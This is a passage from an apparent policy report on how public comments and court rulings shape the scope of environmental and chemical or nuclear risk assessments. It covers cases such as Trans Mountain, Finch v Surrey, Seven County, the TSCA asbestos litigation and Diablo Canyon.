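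Few researchers have studied scoping comments directly. Borioni and colleagues describe the effects of scoping practice as "largely under-researched", and Ulibarri and colleagues note that public records from this stage are lacking. The transport survey comes closest, but it measures only officials' impressions. There is no good estimate of how often people get an omitted matter into an assessment by asking for it during scoping.

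To estimate how often public input changes an environmental assessment, a researcher would need the agency's list of issues from before the public commented, the scoping letters, the draft statement, and the staff's internal work plan, which is harder to obtain.

All the US figures also predate the 2025 repeal of the national scoping rules. Where agencies such as the Department of Energy now publish only a final statement, researchers will have no draft to compare it with.

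### Whose comments count

The percentage of changed statements does not show whose comments led to the changes. Eckerd (2014), whose results Ulibarri and colleagues report, looked at individual comments on environmental impact statements. Agencies only minimally acknowledged more than half of them, and at some agencies the figure was as high as 80%. Organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to receive a substantive response. According to *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, citizens often feel disenfranchised at every main stage of the comment process.

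Rulemaking allows a more exact comparison because a US agency writing a binding regulation publishes a proposed text, takes comments and then issues a final text, so researchers can follow each requirement from one version to the next. Fan and Yao (2026) did this for the EPA in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matching 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to particular obligations, such as an emission limit, a deadline or a reporting duty. They used a language model to extract the obligations and match the comments, and checked samples of its work by hand.

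The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Much of this gap may come from differences between rules rather than from responsiveness to comments, since some rules attract both more comments and more revision. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for obligations that five or more commenters had addressed. The 95% confidence interval, 0.83 to 2.87, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

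The side commenters took also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. An agency evidently changes a lot of text for its own reasons, which is another cause for caution when it credits the public for nearly every change to an environmental impact statement.

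Fan and Yao also compared organisations with individuals, using 116 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had altered. Organisations made up most of the commenters in 87% of cases where the agency had only polished the wording, and in 57% of cases where it had changed the substance. The two groups tend to comment on different rules, and the evidence within a single rulemaking was inconclusive, so this difference does not mean that individuals persuade the EPA more easily. The researchers had to guess which commenters were organisations from the titles of the comments, because the public data omit the organisations' names.

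They conclude that the main inequality arises before the agency reads any letters. People differ in whether they can find the rules that affect them, understand the text and identify the obligation they want to change. The problem is likely to be worse in disputes about scope, where objectors have no text to point to.

A larger study of rule-making found more favourable results. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to link them to proposed rules, agency responses and final rules. It linked about 18% of the comments to a response. Agencies agreed with 25% of those comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When agencies modified a provision, they adopted wording from 11% of the comments on it and took up the substance of another 12% in their own words. For provisions they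 added to the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%.

Added provisions are the nearest equivalent in rule-making to a widened scope. Spangher and colleagues calculated the higher figures for these provisions only from comments that matched something the agency had added, leaving out requests for additions that it refused. A village therefore cannot use the 26% to estimate how likely an agency is to grant a request to add a missing subject.

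Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a substantive change. Agencies answered comments on a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments, but rarely changed policy because of them. A long reply may therefore show only that the agency expects a lawsuit. The villagers' request to add tankers to the risk assessment is substantive, so its chance of success is probably lower than the overall averages suggest.

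### The conditions under which participation works

*Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) reviews the research for the US National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions. The council's panel concluded that participation, when agencies do it well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can lead to better results for the environment, but that when done badly it can leave people more distrustful than before. The panel did not recommend a single format because it thought how an agency runs the process matters more than whether it holds a hearing or appoints a committee.

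Much of the panel's advice is that an agency should know why it is consulting, commit to using what it learns, provide enough money and staff, and consult early enough to affect the decision. The hearing on the Brazilian port terminal came too late, after the consultants had written the statement. In the transport survey, 33 of the 46 states said their own staff's commitment helped determine how effective public involvement was, and 38 mentioned the public's level of interest.

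The panel also recommended that the people affected help formulate the problem and design the process. This recommendation bears most directly on scope, because people involved that early can ask whether a terminal study includes ships before anyone has hired the engineers. Comment periods on draft statements do not satisfy this recommendation, however long they last, because the agency has already formulated the problem alone.

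For decisions that depend heavily on science, the panel wanted agencies to publish the relevant data and analysis, state their assumptions and uncertainties, and address both facts and values while keeping the two separate. It also wanted agencies to be ready to reconsider earlier conclusions, and either to have the official analysis independently reviewed or to conduct a joint inquiry with the people affected. A joint inquiry would give the villagers some say over methods, the area where the transport departments reported the least public influence.

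The evidence for these conditions comes largely from case studies. Beierle (2002) coded 239 published cases of public involvement in environmental decisions and found that most showed evidence that participants improved the decision, and that more intensive processes produced better results. But researchers may prefer to write up interesting successes, and an agency that sets up an intensive process may already be more willing to change its plans. Either tendency would make participation look more effective than it is.

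Regular contact with the people who write the assessment may influence decisions more than the document itself. Ulibarri and colleagues cite Hansen and colleagues (2013), who found that an environmental statement had little effect on the final decisions but that the working group formed to prepare it did influence them. If that holds elsewhere, a village association would gain more from a seat in the working group than from sending more letters.

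## Court rulings on what project assessments must cover

Affected parties can get a project's whole approval cancelled by challenging the scope of its assessment in court. But judges normally ask only whether the assessor broke the law, so objectors must argue that the wording of a statute required the assessment to cover what it left out, such as ships. In three recent disputes over oil, courts in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States reached very different answers.

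### Tankers and the Trans Mountain pipeline

The Canadian case closely resembles the invented oil terminal. In December 2013, Trans Mountain applied to build about 987 km of new pipeline between Edmonton, Alberta, and Burnaby, next to Vancouver. The project would increase the number of tankers loading at Burnaby from about five to 34 a month, and up to 71% of the oil in the expanded system could leave by sea.

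The National Energy Board, then the federal pipeline regulator, settled the scope in April 2014 and defined the project as ending at the marine terminal, which left out the ships. It promised to consider the ships under a different law, as part of the general public interest, and told the company to submit worst-case spill scenarios. The Tsleil-Waututh Nation, whose main community lies about 3 km across the inlet from the terminal, challenged the definition in court. It lost that early appeal in September 2016, but the judges left it free to raise the point again.

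In its 2016 report, the Board found that the tankers would probably significantly harm the endangered southern resident killer whales and Indigenous cultural practices connected with them. Yet it advised the cabinet that the project was not likely to cause significant environmental harm. It could say both only because it had not counted the tankers as part of "the project". The cabinet approved the pipeline that November.

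First Nations, the cities of Vancouver and Burnaby and two conservation groups sued. In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal rejected most of their criticisms of the Board but found that it had made "one critical error" by excluding the tankers from the project. The assessment statute defined a project to include any physical activity "incidental" to it. The closest the Board came to giving a reason for the exclusion was that it did not regulate shipping, but the court held that the statute did not limit incidental activities to those the Board regulated. The Board should have asked, for example, whether shipping complemented the pipeline and whether Trans Mountain could influence it. Trans Mountain clearly had that influence, because it could refuse to load any tanker that failed its acceptance standard.

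The government and the company also argued that the assessment was complete because the Board had studied the tankers anyway. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the cabinet had learned enough about the harm to the whales. But if the tankers were part of the project, the Species at Risk Act required the Board to ensure that somebody took measures to lessen that harm. The Board had recommended no specific measures, because shipping routes and speeds were a matter for Transport Canada, which had said it was not considering changes to either to protect marine mammals. The court held that the cabinet needed a list of every feasible measure before it could decide.

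The court quashed the approval. Another reason for doing so was that the government had not properly consulted the Indigenous applicants in the last stage before the decision, so the cabinet would have had to decide again even if the Board had included the tankers from the start.

The court rejected objections about missing alternatives. Burnaby wanted a fuller study of other terminal sites. Trans Mountain had answered that one of them, Roberts Bank, would cost $1.2 billion more to build and need more land, and the court deferred to the Board's expertise on that judgement. The court was much stricter about what the Board had to include in the project than about which alternatives it had to consider.

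The cabinet sent the matter back to the National Energy Board for reassessment on 20 September 2018. Three weeks later, the Board added the shipping route to the project, out to the 12-nautical-mile limit of Canada's territorial sea. It reported on 22 February 2019, meeting a 155-day deadline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Canada's NEB recommends approval of Trans Mountain Pipeline* (2019). In its *Reconsideration Report* (2019), the Board concluded that the shipping was likely to cause significant harm to the whales and that the ships' greenhouse gas emissions would probably be significant too. It still recommended approval because it thought the project's benefits justified these effects.

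The cabinet approved the pipeline again on 18 June 2019, by which time the government owned it. According to the order in the Canada Gazette (2019), the official finding was now that the project was likely to cause significant harm "that can be justified in the circumstances". The same court dismissed a further challenge, about consultation, in 2020.

The reassessment's main practical result was 16 recommendations to the government on matters outside the company's control, such as underwater noise, oil spill response and the cumulative effects of shipping. The cabinet promised to carry out all of them. Tankers began loading from the expanded pipeline in May 2024, and some of the work was still unfinished, according to *Feds slow-walk promise to help protect killer whales* (2024) in Canada's National Observer. Ministers had given environmental groups no timeline for the programme to offset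 the added noise.

The Government of Canada's *Canada Energy Regulator 16 Recommendations* gives a more favourable account, listing better compensation for oil spills, seasonal limits on ships near the whales, and underwater microphones that track noise along the route. But the government decided that assessing the risks of ship traffic jointly with the United States was unnecessary. The Board had also asked it to manage cumulative effects, and the government described its commitment as "advancing knowledge in support of managing" them.

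The whales numbered 74 in 2024, down from 99 in 2001, and the government later refused conservation groups an emergency order to protect them, as The Narwhal reported. These numbers are little help in judging the ruling, because the whales were in decline long before the new tankers arrived and the Board expected the project's ships to make up at most 13.9% of traffic in most of the area.

### Burning the oil from Horse Hill

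The objector in *Finch v Surrey County Council* was Sarah Finch, a local resident acting for a campaign group. A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill, in southern England, over 20 years. In its scoping opinion, the council advised the developer to consider the warming effect of the oil and gas the wells would produce, but the developer counted only the greenhouse gases released within the site boundary. The council accepted this and granted permission in September 2019.

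The assessment included about 141,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from the site itself but omitted the roughly 10.6 million tonnes that burning the oil would release, some 75 times as much.

UK regulations require an assessment to cover a project's significant "direct and indirect" effects, so the courts had to decide whether emissions from burning the oil elsewhere were an effect of extracting it. The High Court held that in law they were not. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought each council could decide for itself. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2024), the justices ruled by three to two that the emissions were an effect of the project and that the permission was unlawful.

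Lord Leggatt, for the majority, treated the question as one of cause and effect. Nobody could burn this oil unless the developer extracted it, and both sides agreed that if the developer extracted it, refineries would process it and somebody would inevitably burn it. Extraction was thus necessary and sufficient for the emissions, which is about as strong as a causal link can be. The emissions were easy to estimate, and the council had produced a figure for the court case. It did not matter that they would occur elsewhere, because the law set no geographical limit and the gas has the same effect on the climate wherever it escapes.

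The High Court judge had feared that if an oil well's assessment had to include emissions from burning the fuel, a steelworks' assessment might have to include those from every car and aircraft containing its steel. Lord Leggatt answered that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably say that no meaningful estimate is possible. Refining oil, he said, changes neither its basic nature nor its intended use. Assessments need to cover only effects that are likely and, in words quoted by the New Law Journal, "capable of meaningful assessment".

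All five justices rejected the Court of Appeal's view that each council should decide the question for itself. Under that view, two councils could have reached opposite conclusions on the same facts and both been right.

Lord Sales, dissenting, argued that national governments deal with emissions from fuel through national policy, and that it would be constitutionally inappropriate for a county council to decide based on its own views about those emissions. He also thought that an effect "of the project" did not naturally include emissions from burning the oil elsewhere. It is unclear how a county council should weigh 10.6 million tonnes against the world's total emissions, but that difficulty bears more on who should decide than on what the assessment should contain. The majority required the council to know the consequences before deciding, not to refuse permission.

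The application went back to the council for a new decision, as the Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch* explains. The operator stopped producing oil at Horse Hill in October 2024. The ruling soon affected larger projects. In September 2024, the High Court quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England, because the government had not properly assessed the emissions from burning the coal. In May 2025, the EFTA Court, which interprets European rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, also treated emissions from burning oil and gas as effects of extracting them.

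In January 2025, a Scottish court found the approvals of two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, unlawful for the same reason. Rosebank is the largest undeveloped oil field in UK waters, and Jackdaw is a gas field. The government had already conceded that the approvals were unlawful. The judge let construction continue but barred the companies from extracting oil or gas until ministers had decided again whether to approve the fields.

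In June 2025, the government published guidance on assessing these emissions. That autumn, the energy company Equinor submitted a new estimate of nearly 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for Rosebank. Ministers had not made a new decision on either field by the end of 2025.

### Separate projects and the Uinta Basin Railway

The American dispute concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The Board did not fully analyse the extra drilling the railway might encourage or the refining of the oil, much of it on the Gulf Coast. Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups sued under NEPA. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in their favour and cancelled the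 approval.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an impact statement. How far this departs from earlier law is disputed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) comments that the Court "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified, or perhaps announced entirely new standards".

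The Court also held that NEPA concerns the effects of the proposed project, not those of other projects that may follow it. Other companies would do the drilling and refining, and the Board had no authority over them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this holds even if the later projects are foreseeable or would never happen without the first one. An agency must still consider the project's own effects, even distant ones, such as run-off that kills fish many miles downstream.

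The justices voted unanimously but disagreed on the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues supported the result on the narrower ground that what other companies did with the oil was not a lawful reason for the Board to reject the railway. SCOTUSblog reported that she criticised the majority for relying on policy considerations.

The Canadian court had rejected the argument that a regulator can leave out an activity because it has no power over it, but Kavanaugh accepted nearly the same argument. In the United States, the fishing villages in the terminal example could argue that a tanker carrying the terminal's oil is more like a train on the new railway, which the Board did study, than like a distant refinery. But a court would now probably accept any reasonable explanation for leaving the tankers out.

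Lower courts began applying the decision within weeks. In June 2025, the appeals court for the western states found that the government had not adequately explained its choice of alternatives for Willow, an oil project in Alaska, but left the approval in force while officials fixed the error. Later that year, the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal review that covered a short stretch of gas pipeline at the Mexican border but not the much longer Texas pipeline that would supply it.

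The Willow ruling illustrates a less noticed part of *Seven County*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out that the Supreme Court recognised that a flawed review does not always require judges to cancel the approval. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, predicted that more projects would therefore go ahead even when a court found a mistake. Objectors who win in such cases may get a better review of a project that is already under construction.

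The EPA's proposal to leave out most separate projects relies on the ruling, and Guillén reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made similar changes to its own rules in June 2026.

### How far the rulings moved the boundary

| Question | Trans Mountain | Horse Hill | Uinta Basin Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did affected parties raise the matter? | Yes, from 2014 | Yes | Yes |
| Did the assessor include it in the scope? | Yes, after the ruling | Not before the ruling; the law now requires it | No |
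| Did the assessor analyse it? | Yes, much of it before the ruling | Only as an estimate for the court case | Not fully |
| Did the decision change? | Same pipeline approved, with a new finding and 16 recommendations | Permission cancelled | No lasting change; the Supreme Court reversed the cancellation |

The Trans Mountain ruling did not widen the assessment much, because the Board had already studied the harm to the whales. The main change was that the Board could no longer call the project's effects insignificant and had to tell the cabinet what the government could do about them.

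Rosebank is a clearer example of a court ruling that widened an assessment. The developer's original assessment left out the emissions from burning the oil. A court held that this was unlawful, and the new assessment includes them. Changes in an assessment can rarely be traced this clearly to a comment letter. Trans Mountain shows that a wider assessment does not always change the decision.

### The argument about delay

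Kavanaugh's opinion in *Seven County* also argues for narrow assessments. In his view, litigation had turned a modest 1970 law into a serious obstacle. "Fewer projects make it to the finish line", he wrote, and those that do cost more. Delay harms people as well as companies, including those who would have had work or cleaner energy from a project that never started. These people rarely appear in court. A narrow scope also lets developers predict what they must study, and gives agencies less reason for the defensive work that Bagley described.

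Trans Mountain gives some idea of how much of a project's delay comes from disputes over scope. The project took more than ten years from application to first tanker, including about nine and a half months between the court quashing the first approval and the cabinet approving the pipeline again. The Board spent 155 days of that time reassessing shipping, and the cabinet then extended its own deadline to finish consulting Indigenous peoples. The nine and a half months probably understate the effect on the schedule, because the company also had to stop and restart construction. But the Board could have avoided this part of the lawsuit by including the tankers in 2014, when it was already collecting information about them.

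At Horse Hill, too, the missing analysis would have taken little work, because the council could have estimated the emissions with an established method. The litigation over whether it had to do so lasted more than four years.

The railway is a harder case, because nobody could say exactly which wells companies would drill or which refineries would take the oil. The argument for a narrow scope is strongest there, since a duty to study such effects can produce hundreds of pages of guesswork. Lord Leggatt's limit addresses this problem by letting assessors leave out what they cannot meaningfully estimate, though they must still study a large and certain effect that they can estimate easily. Under *Seven County*, an agency may leave out even a large and predictable effect if it comes from another company's project.

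Biber (2026), in *NEPA is an environmental protection law*, argues that procedure shapes substantive outcomes. Some supporters of a narrow scope disagree, regarding NEPA as mere procedure that can be cut without harming the environment. The 16 Trans Mountain recommendations give Biber's argument some support, because the Board made them only after the court had sent it back to study the ships. However, the government's progress on them has been uneven, which limits how much they prove.

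### Who gets to court, and when

Rulings like these are a poor guide to how often objectors succeed. People sue when a statute gives them an argument and they can find a lawyer, and the highest courts mostly choose cases in which the law is unsettled. Disputes that are settled, or that villagers drop because they cannot pay, produce no judgment. Readers also cannot tell from a ruling how many assessors widened or narrowed other studies because of it.

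Taking part in a hearing is expensive, even before anyone sues. The Tsleil-Waututh Nation asked for $766,047 to participate in the Board's hearing on the pipeline and received $40,000 plus travel costs for two people. The Squamish Nation asked for $293,350 and received $44,720. The applicants generally considered the funding inadequate. Those who reached the final judgment had found other money, and other groups with equally good objections may well have been unable to.

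Court rulings also come late. More than four years passed between the Board's decision to leave out the tankers and the ruling against it. The Supreme Court ruled on Finch's challenge almost five years after the council granted permission, and the operator was producing oil in the meantime.

A case from Guam, a US territory in the Pacific, is about when a federal action becomes final enough to challenge in court, according to Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court*. The Air Force wants to destroy expired munitions by detonating them on Tarague Beach and has applied to the territory's environmental agency for a permit. A local group, Prutehi Guåhan, argues that the Air Force should have done a NEPA review first.

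The Supreme Court heard the case on 7 October 2026. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the justices seemed wary of ruling that the pending permit barred the group from suing. The Court normally decides each term's cases by early the following July. If the group wins, objectors elsewhere will have a stronger argument for suing while an agency can still change its plans fairly cheaply. If the Air Force wins, objectors may have to wait for a permit, by which time the agency will have invested more in its chosen site.

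## Court rulings on the scope of chemical and nuclear risk assessments

The studies for the pipeline, the oil wells and the railway described how each project would affect its surroundings. Regulators of chemicals and nuclear sites also have to decide whether a particular hazard is small enough to accept. Safety cases are written to show that a hazard is that small, so lawsuits over what chemical and nuclear risk assessments left out are the closest legal precedent for disputes about safety cases.

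### The scope document for a chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), passed by the US Congress in 1976 and substantially amended in 2016, requires the EPA to evaluate the risks of chemicals already on the market. Within six months of designating a chemical as high priority, the agency must publish a scope document listing the hazards, exposures, conditions of use and especially exposed or susceptible groups it expects to consider. The EPA normally has three years to finish the evaluation and must ignore costs when it judges the risk. If it finds an "unreasonable risk", it must regulate the chemical enough to eliminate that risk.

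The conditions of use are the intended, known or "reasonably foreseen" circumstances in which people make, process, distribute, use or dispose of the chemical.

Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the EPA must publish a draft scope within three months and take comments for 45 days. The EPA's own regulations require this comment period, while the Act guarantees one only later, on the draft evaluation. Delays have also made it less useful. The EPA designated five chemicals for risk evaluation in December 2024 and published a draft scope for one of them, vinyl chloride, the next month. By mid-2026 it had still not published the other four, so workers who handle acrylonitrile, for example, had no draft scope to check for omissions.

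### Asbestos already in buildings

Companies stopped making asbestos insulation decades ago, but it remains in many older buildings, where an electrician who drills through a wall can breathe in the fibres. In July 2017, the EPA issued a rule on how it would evaluate chemicals, and in the preamble it excluded what it called legacy activities:

- legacy uses, such as insulation that is still in place but that nobody makes any more;
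- associated disposal, which means discarding those products in the future;
- legacy disposal, which covers waste that people have already discarded.

The EPA reasoned that Congress wanted it to focus on chemicals that companies still make and sell. This reasoning has some practical appeal, because the agency can ban new brake linings but cannot undo the installation of insulation in 1965, though it can control how people disturb and remove that insulation.

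The exclusion also meant that the evaluation left out five of the six types of asbestos that the law recognises. By then, US companies imported only chrysotile, and the other five types remained almost entirely in the old products that had been excluded.

Environmental and health groups, the United Steelworkers union and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They lost on two of their three main points. They feared that the EPA would declare uses safe one at a time without adding up the exposures, but the judges found the rule too ambiguous to show that the agency would do this. They also argued that the rule let the agency drop uses from an evaluation, but the judges found that the provisions they had challenged did not give it that power.

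The objectors won most of the third point. In *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. USEPA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that excluding legacy uses and associated disposal contradicted the plain language of the Act. Insulation in a wall is still in use, and its disposal is foreseeable, whether or not any company still makes more. The court let the EPA leave out waste already discarded, since its disposal was in the past. As in the Trans Mountain case, the objectors won on the meaning of a statutory definition and did not have to prove how dangerous the omitted activity was.

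The EPA nevertheless left the legacy uses out of its first asbestos evaluation, which it finished at the end of 2020, and deferred them to a second part. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization sued again and obtained an agreement requiring the agency to finish the second part by December 2024. The EPA then published a new draft scope, took comments and completed the second part on time.

In its first evaluation, the EPA found unreasonable risks from chrysotile in products such as brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that chlorine manufacturers use. In the second, it found that asbestos in old materials also presents an unreasonable risk, mainly when people disturb it. Intact material that is left alone is unlikely to harm anyone. The people at risk include construction and demolition workers, maintenance staff, firefighters and people who renovate their own homes. The EPA could not have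 reached these later findings in the first evaluation, because it had excluded buildings and most fibre types.

This is strong evidence that affected people widened an assessment. The EPA had put the exclusion in writing, a court rejected it at their request, and the agency then analysed the missing uses and found a serious risk. The regulations that should follow have been delayed. The EPA missed a December 2025 deadline to propose a rule on legacy asbestos, and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization sued again in April 2026. In June, the agency asked for more information and postponed the proposal until June 2027, almost ten years after it had issued the exclusion. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes legacy asbestos as still unregulated, although older rules on removal and workplace exposure still apply.

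### Whether the EPA may leave other uses out

*9th Circuit Navigates the Uncharted Space of Lautenberg on Existing Chemicals* points out that the court did not decide in its 2019 ruling whether the EPA must review all uses of a chemical together, or whether it must include every use in the scope. Successive administrations have since answered both questions differently.

The EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), issued under the Biden administration, amended the rule so that the agency may not exclude any condition of use. The EPA still has some discretion in judging which uses are reasonably foreseeable. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it may also take "a more qualitative approach" to uses that contribute negligibly to the risk. It can therefore include a minor use without spending much time on it, which partly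 answers the complaint that wide scopes produce endless studies.

The Trump administration proposed in September 2025 to reverse much of this. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) explains that the proposal would let the EPA exclude uses and exposures that are unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. The EPA would also make a separate finding for each use instead of one for the whole chemical.

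| Version | Can the EPA leave a use out? | Form of the finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | It excluded legacy activities; otherwise unclear | Ambiguous | Court rejected most of the legacy exclusion in 2019 |
| 2024 rule | No, but it may analyse minor uses lightly | One for the whole chemical | Still in force in mid-2026; a court challenge is on hold |
| 2025 proposal | Yes, if unreasonable risk is unlikely | One for each use | Final rule planned for April 2026, then for July |

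Separate findings for each use of a chemical can miss the total risk to a person exposed in several ways. Suppose the EPA accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for workers, a benchmark it has often used. A maintenance worker faces a risk of 0.6 in 10,000 from replacing gaskets and 0.7 in 10,000 from working near old pipe insulation. Each risk is below the benchmark, but the total, 1.3 in 10,000, is above it. The groups that sued in 2017 were worried about this kind of calculation, and the judges called their fear speculative. If the EPA adopts the proposal, a court may find the concern concrete enough to rule on.

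Letting the EPA exclude uses has a different weakness, because the agency would have to judge a use harmless before evaluating it. In 2017 it might well have decided that old insulation was outside its responsibility. The EPA's best argument for this power is that studying every trivial use may delay its work on the dangerous ones. It was under a court order to complete ten more evaluations by the end of 2026, and by the middle of that year it had published drafts of only three.

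Congress could also change the rules. In 2026, committees in both chambers drafted bills that would renew the EPA's power to collect fees and significantly change the Act, but neither draft had been introduced by mid-year.

### Lawsuits over the resulting restrictions

Affected people can also be left unprotected if the EPA evaluates a use and then chooses not to restrict it. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for a tribe and several nonprofit groups that had objected to such gaps in the rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant. The EPA had declined to regulate four sources of exposure, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) lists as plastics recycling, waste disposal, factory wastewater and contaminated sewage sludge. The court sent the rule back because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving them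 out. The court relied on a section of the Act that tells the EPA to reduce exposure to persistent chemicals, so the ruling may not help people exposed to other substances.

The requirement for substantial evidence can also help industry. In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride. The agency had banned 40 of the 53 uses it examined, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The judges also rejected the underlying risk finding and, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), sharply criticised the agency's methods. They denied a separate petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. An agency that adds a use to an assessment at the request of workers or residents therefore needs evidence about that use that will hold up in court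 if companies sue.

The first asbestos evaluation led to a 2024 ban on the remaining uses of chrysotile. Industry thought the ban went too far. Health groups and two firefighters' unions wanted it to cover more fibre types and uses, and the Steelworkers wanted interim protection for more workers. The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on 19 November, because no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles a party to sue.

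The Steelworkers described thousands of workers who handle asbestos gaskets but named none of them. The firefighters cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at twice the general rate, but Gelman recounts that the judges called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture. The Steelworkers and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization had both won in the Ninth Circuit in 2019. After the Fifth Circuit's ruling, a group that sues there would be wise to file sworn statements from named members with its opening brief.

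### How the nuclear regulator admits an objection

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds hearings of its own on licences, so people near a nuclear site can challenge an assessment before they go to court. To get a hearing, they must show that the licence could affect them and submit at least one admissible "contention", which is a formal statement of what they dispute. A licensing board, usually of three judges, decides whether to admit it. Each contention must meet six conditions:

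- It states the disputed point of law or fact specifically.
- It briefly explains the basis for the objection.
- It falls within the scope of the proceeding.
- It concerns something material to the Commission's decision.
- It gives supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources.
- It shows a genuine dispute by citing the relevant passages of the application or, if something is missing, by identifying the omission and explaining why the law requires the information.

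The Commission calls these rules "strict by design". It tightened them in 1989 because it thought boards had been delaying licences by admitting objections based on little more than speculation. Objectors don't have to prove their case at this stage, but they usually have only 60 days from the official notice to find an expert, read a long technical application and write the contention. They also can't demand documents from the company first.

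People who object to the scope of an assessment face two more obstacles. They cannot challenge one of the Commission's regulations in a licensing hearing unless they obtain a waiver, and waivers are rare. If the Commission adopts the definition of environmental effects it proposed in July 2026, it could presumably cite that definition to refuse to hear a contention about construction dust.

Successfully challenging an omission may also achieve little. When residents contend only that the assessment omits a subject, the company or the Commission's staff can make the contention moot by adding the missing analysis. Residents who think the new analysis is poor must then file another contention that meets all six conditions. In the terminal example, the fishing villages could get tankers included this way, but they would then have to start over to dispute the estimate of 1 spill in 20,000 visits.

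### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon and Oyster Creek

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store used reactor fuel in dry casks at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, filed contentions arguing that the environmental review should consider a terrorist attack on the storage site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to admit them in January 2003, before any hearing on the evidence, and issued the licence in 2004.

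The Commission thought an attack was too remote from the licence to count as one of its effects. It added that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss security.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit judges rejected all four of the Commission's arguments for not assessing the risk of an attack. They found the claim that an attack was too speculative to consider hard to reconcile with the Commission's heavy spending on protecting nuclear sites. They said an agency without a reliable number could describe a risk in words. They did not accept that asking about an attack meant asking for the worst imaginable case, and they held that secrecy might limit what the Commission published but did not excuse it from doing the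 analysis. They left the method and the conclusion to the Commission.

The local reporter Welsh wrote that Jane Swanson of Mothers for Peace called the ruling a monumental victory. Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. One question in the Justice Department's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* brief was whether the Commission had to consider an attack "even if the risk is not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". In January 2007, the Court declined to hear the case.

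The Commission's staff published a short supplement to the environmental assessment that August. They considered scenarios such as a ground assault and an aircraft crash and concluded that a successful attack was very unlikely. Even in the most severe plausible scenario, they expected the nearest resident to receive less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for a nuclear worker. They again found no significant impact.

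Mothers for Peace objected that it could not check this result because the important documents were secret. It also argued that the staff had ignored contaminated land and non-fatal illnesses. The Commission agreed to consider a small part of these objections, then ruled in its staff's favour. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see the sensitive material. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the law did not entitle the group to such a hearing and upheld the supplement. By then, the company had been loading casks for more than a year.

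The Third Circuit had meanwhile reached the opposite view on the original question. New Jersey wanted the Commission to study an air attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its licence for 20 years. The court ruled against the state on 31 March 2009, which Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes as creating a split between the appeals courts. The court held that NEPA did not require the study because the link between renewing a licence and a terrorist attack was too remote, since terrorists would have to act and the government's defences would have to fail. It added that the Commission had already considered the likely consequences in a general study, which concluded that they would be no worse than those of a severe accident.

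The Commission chose to follow the 2006 ruling only within the Ninth Circuit, so its environmental review had to cover terrorism only if the reactor was there. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, and the deference it ordered in *Seven County* probably makes the Third Circuit's position easier to defend.

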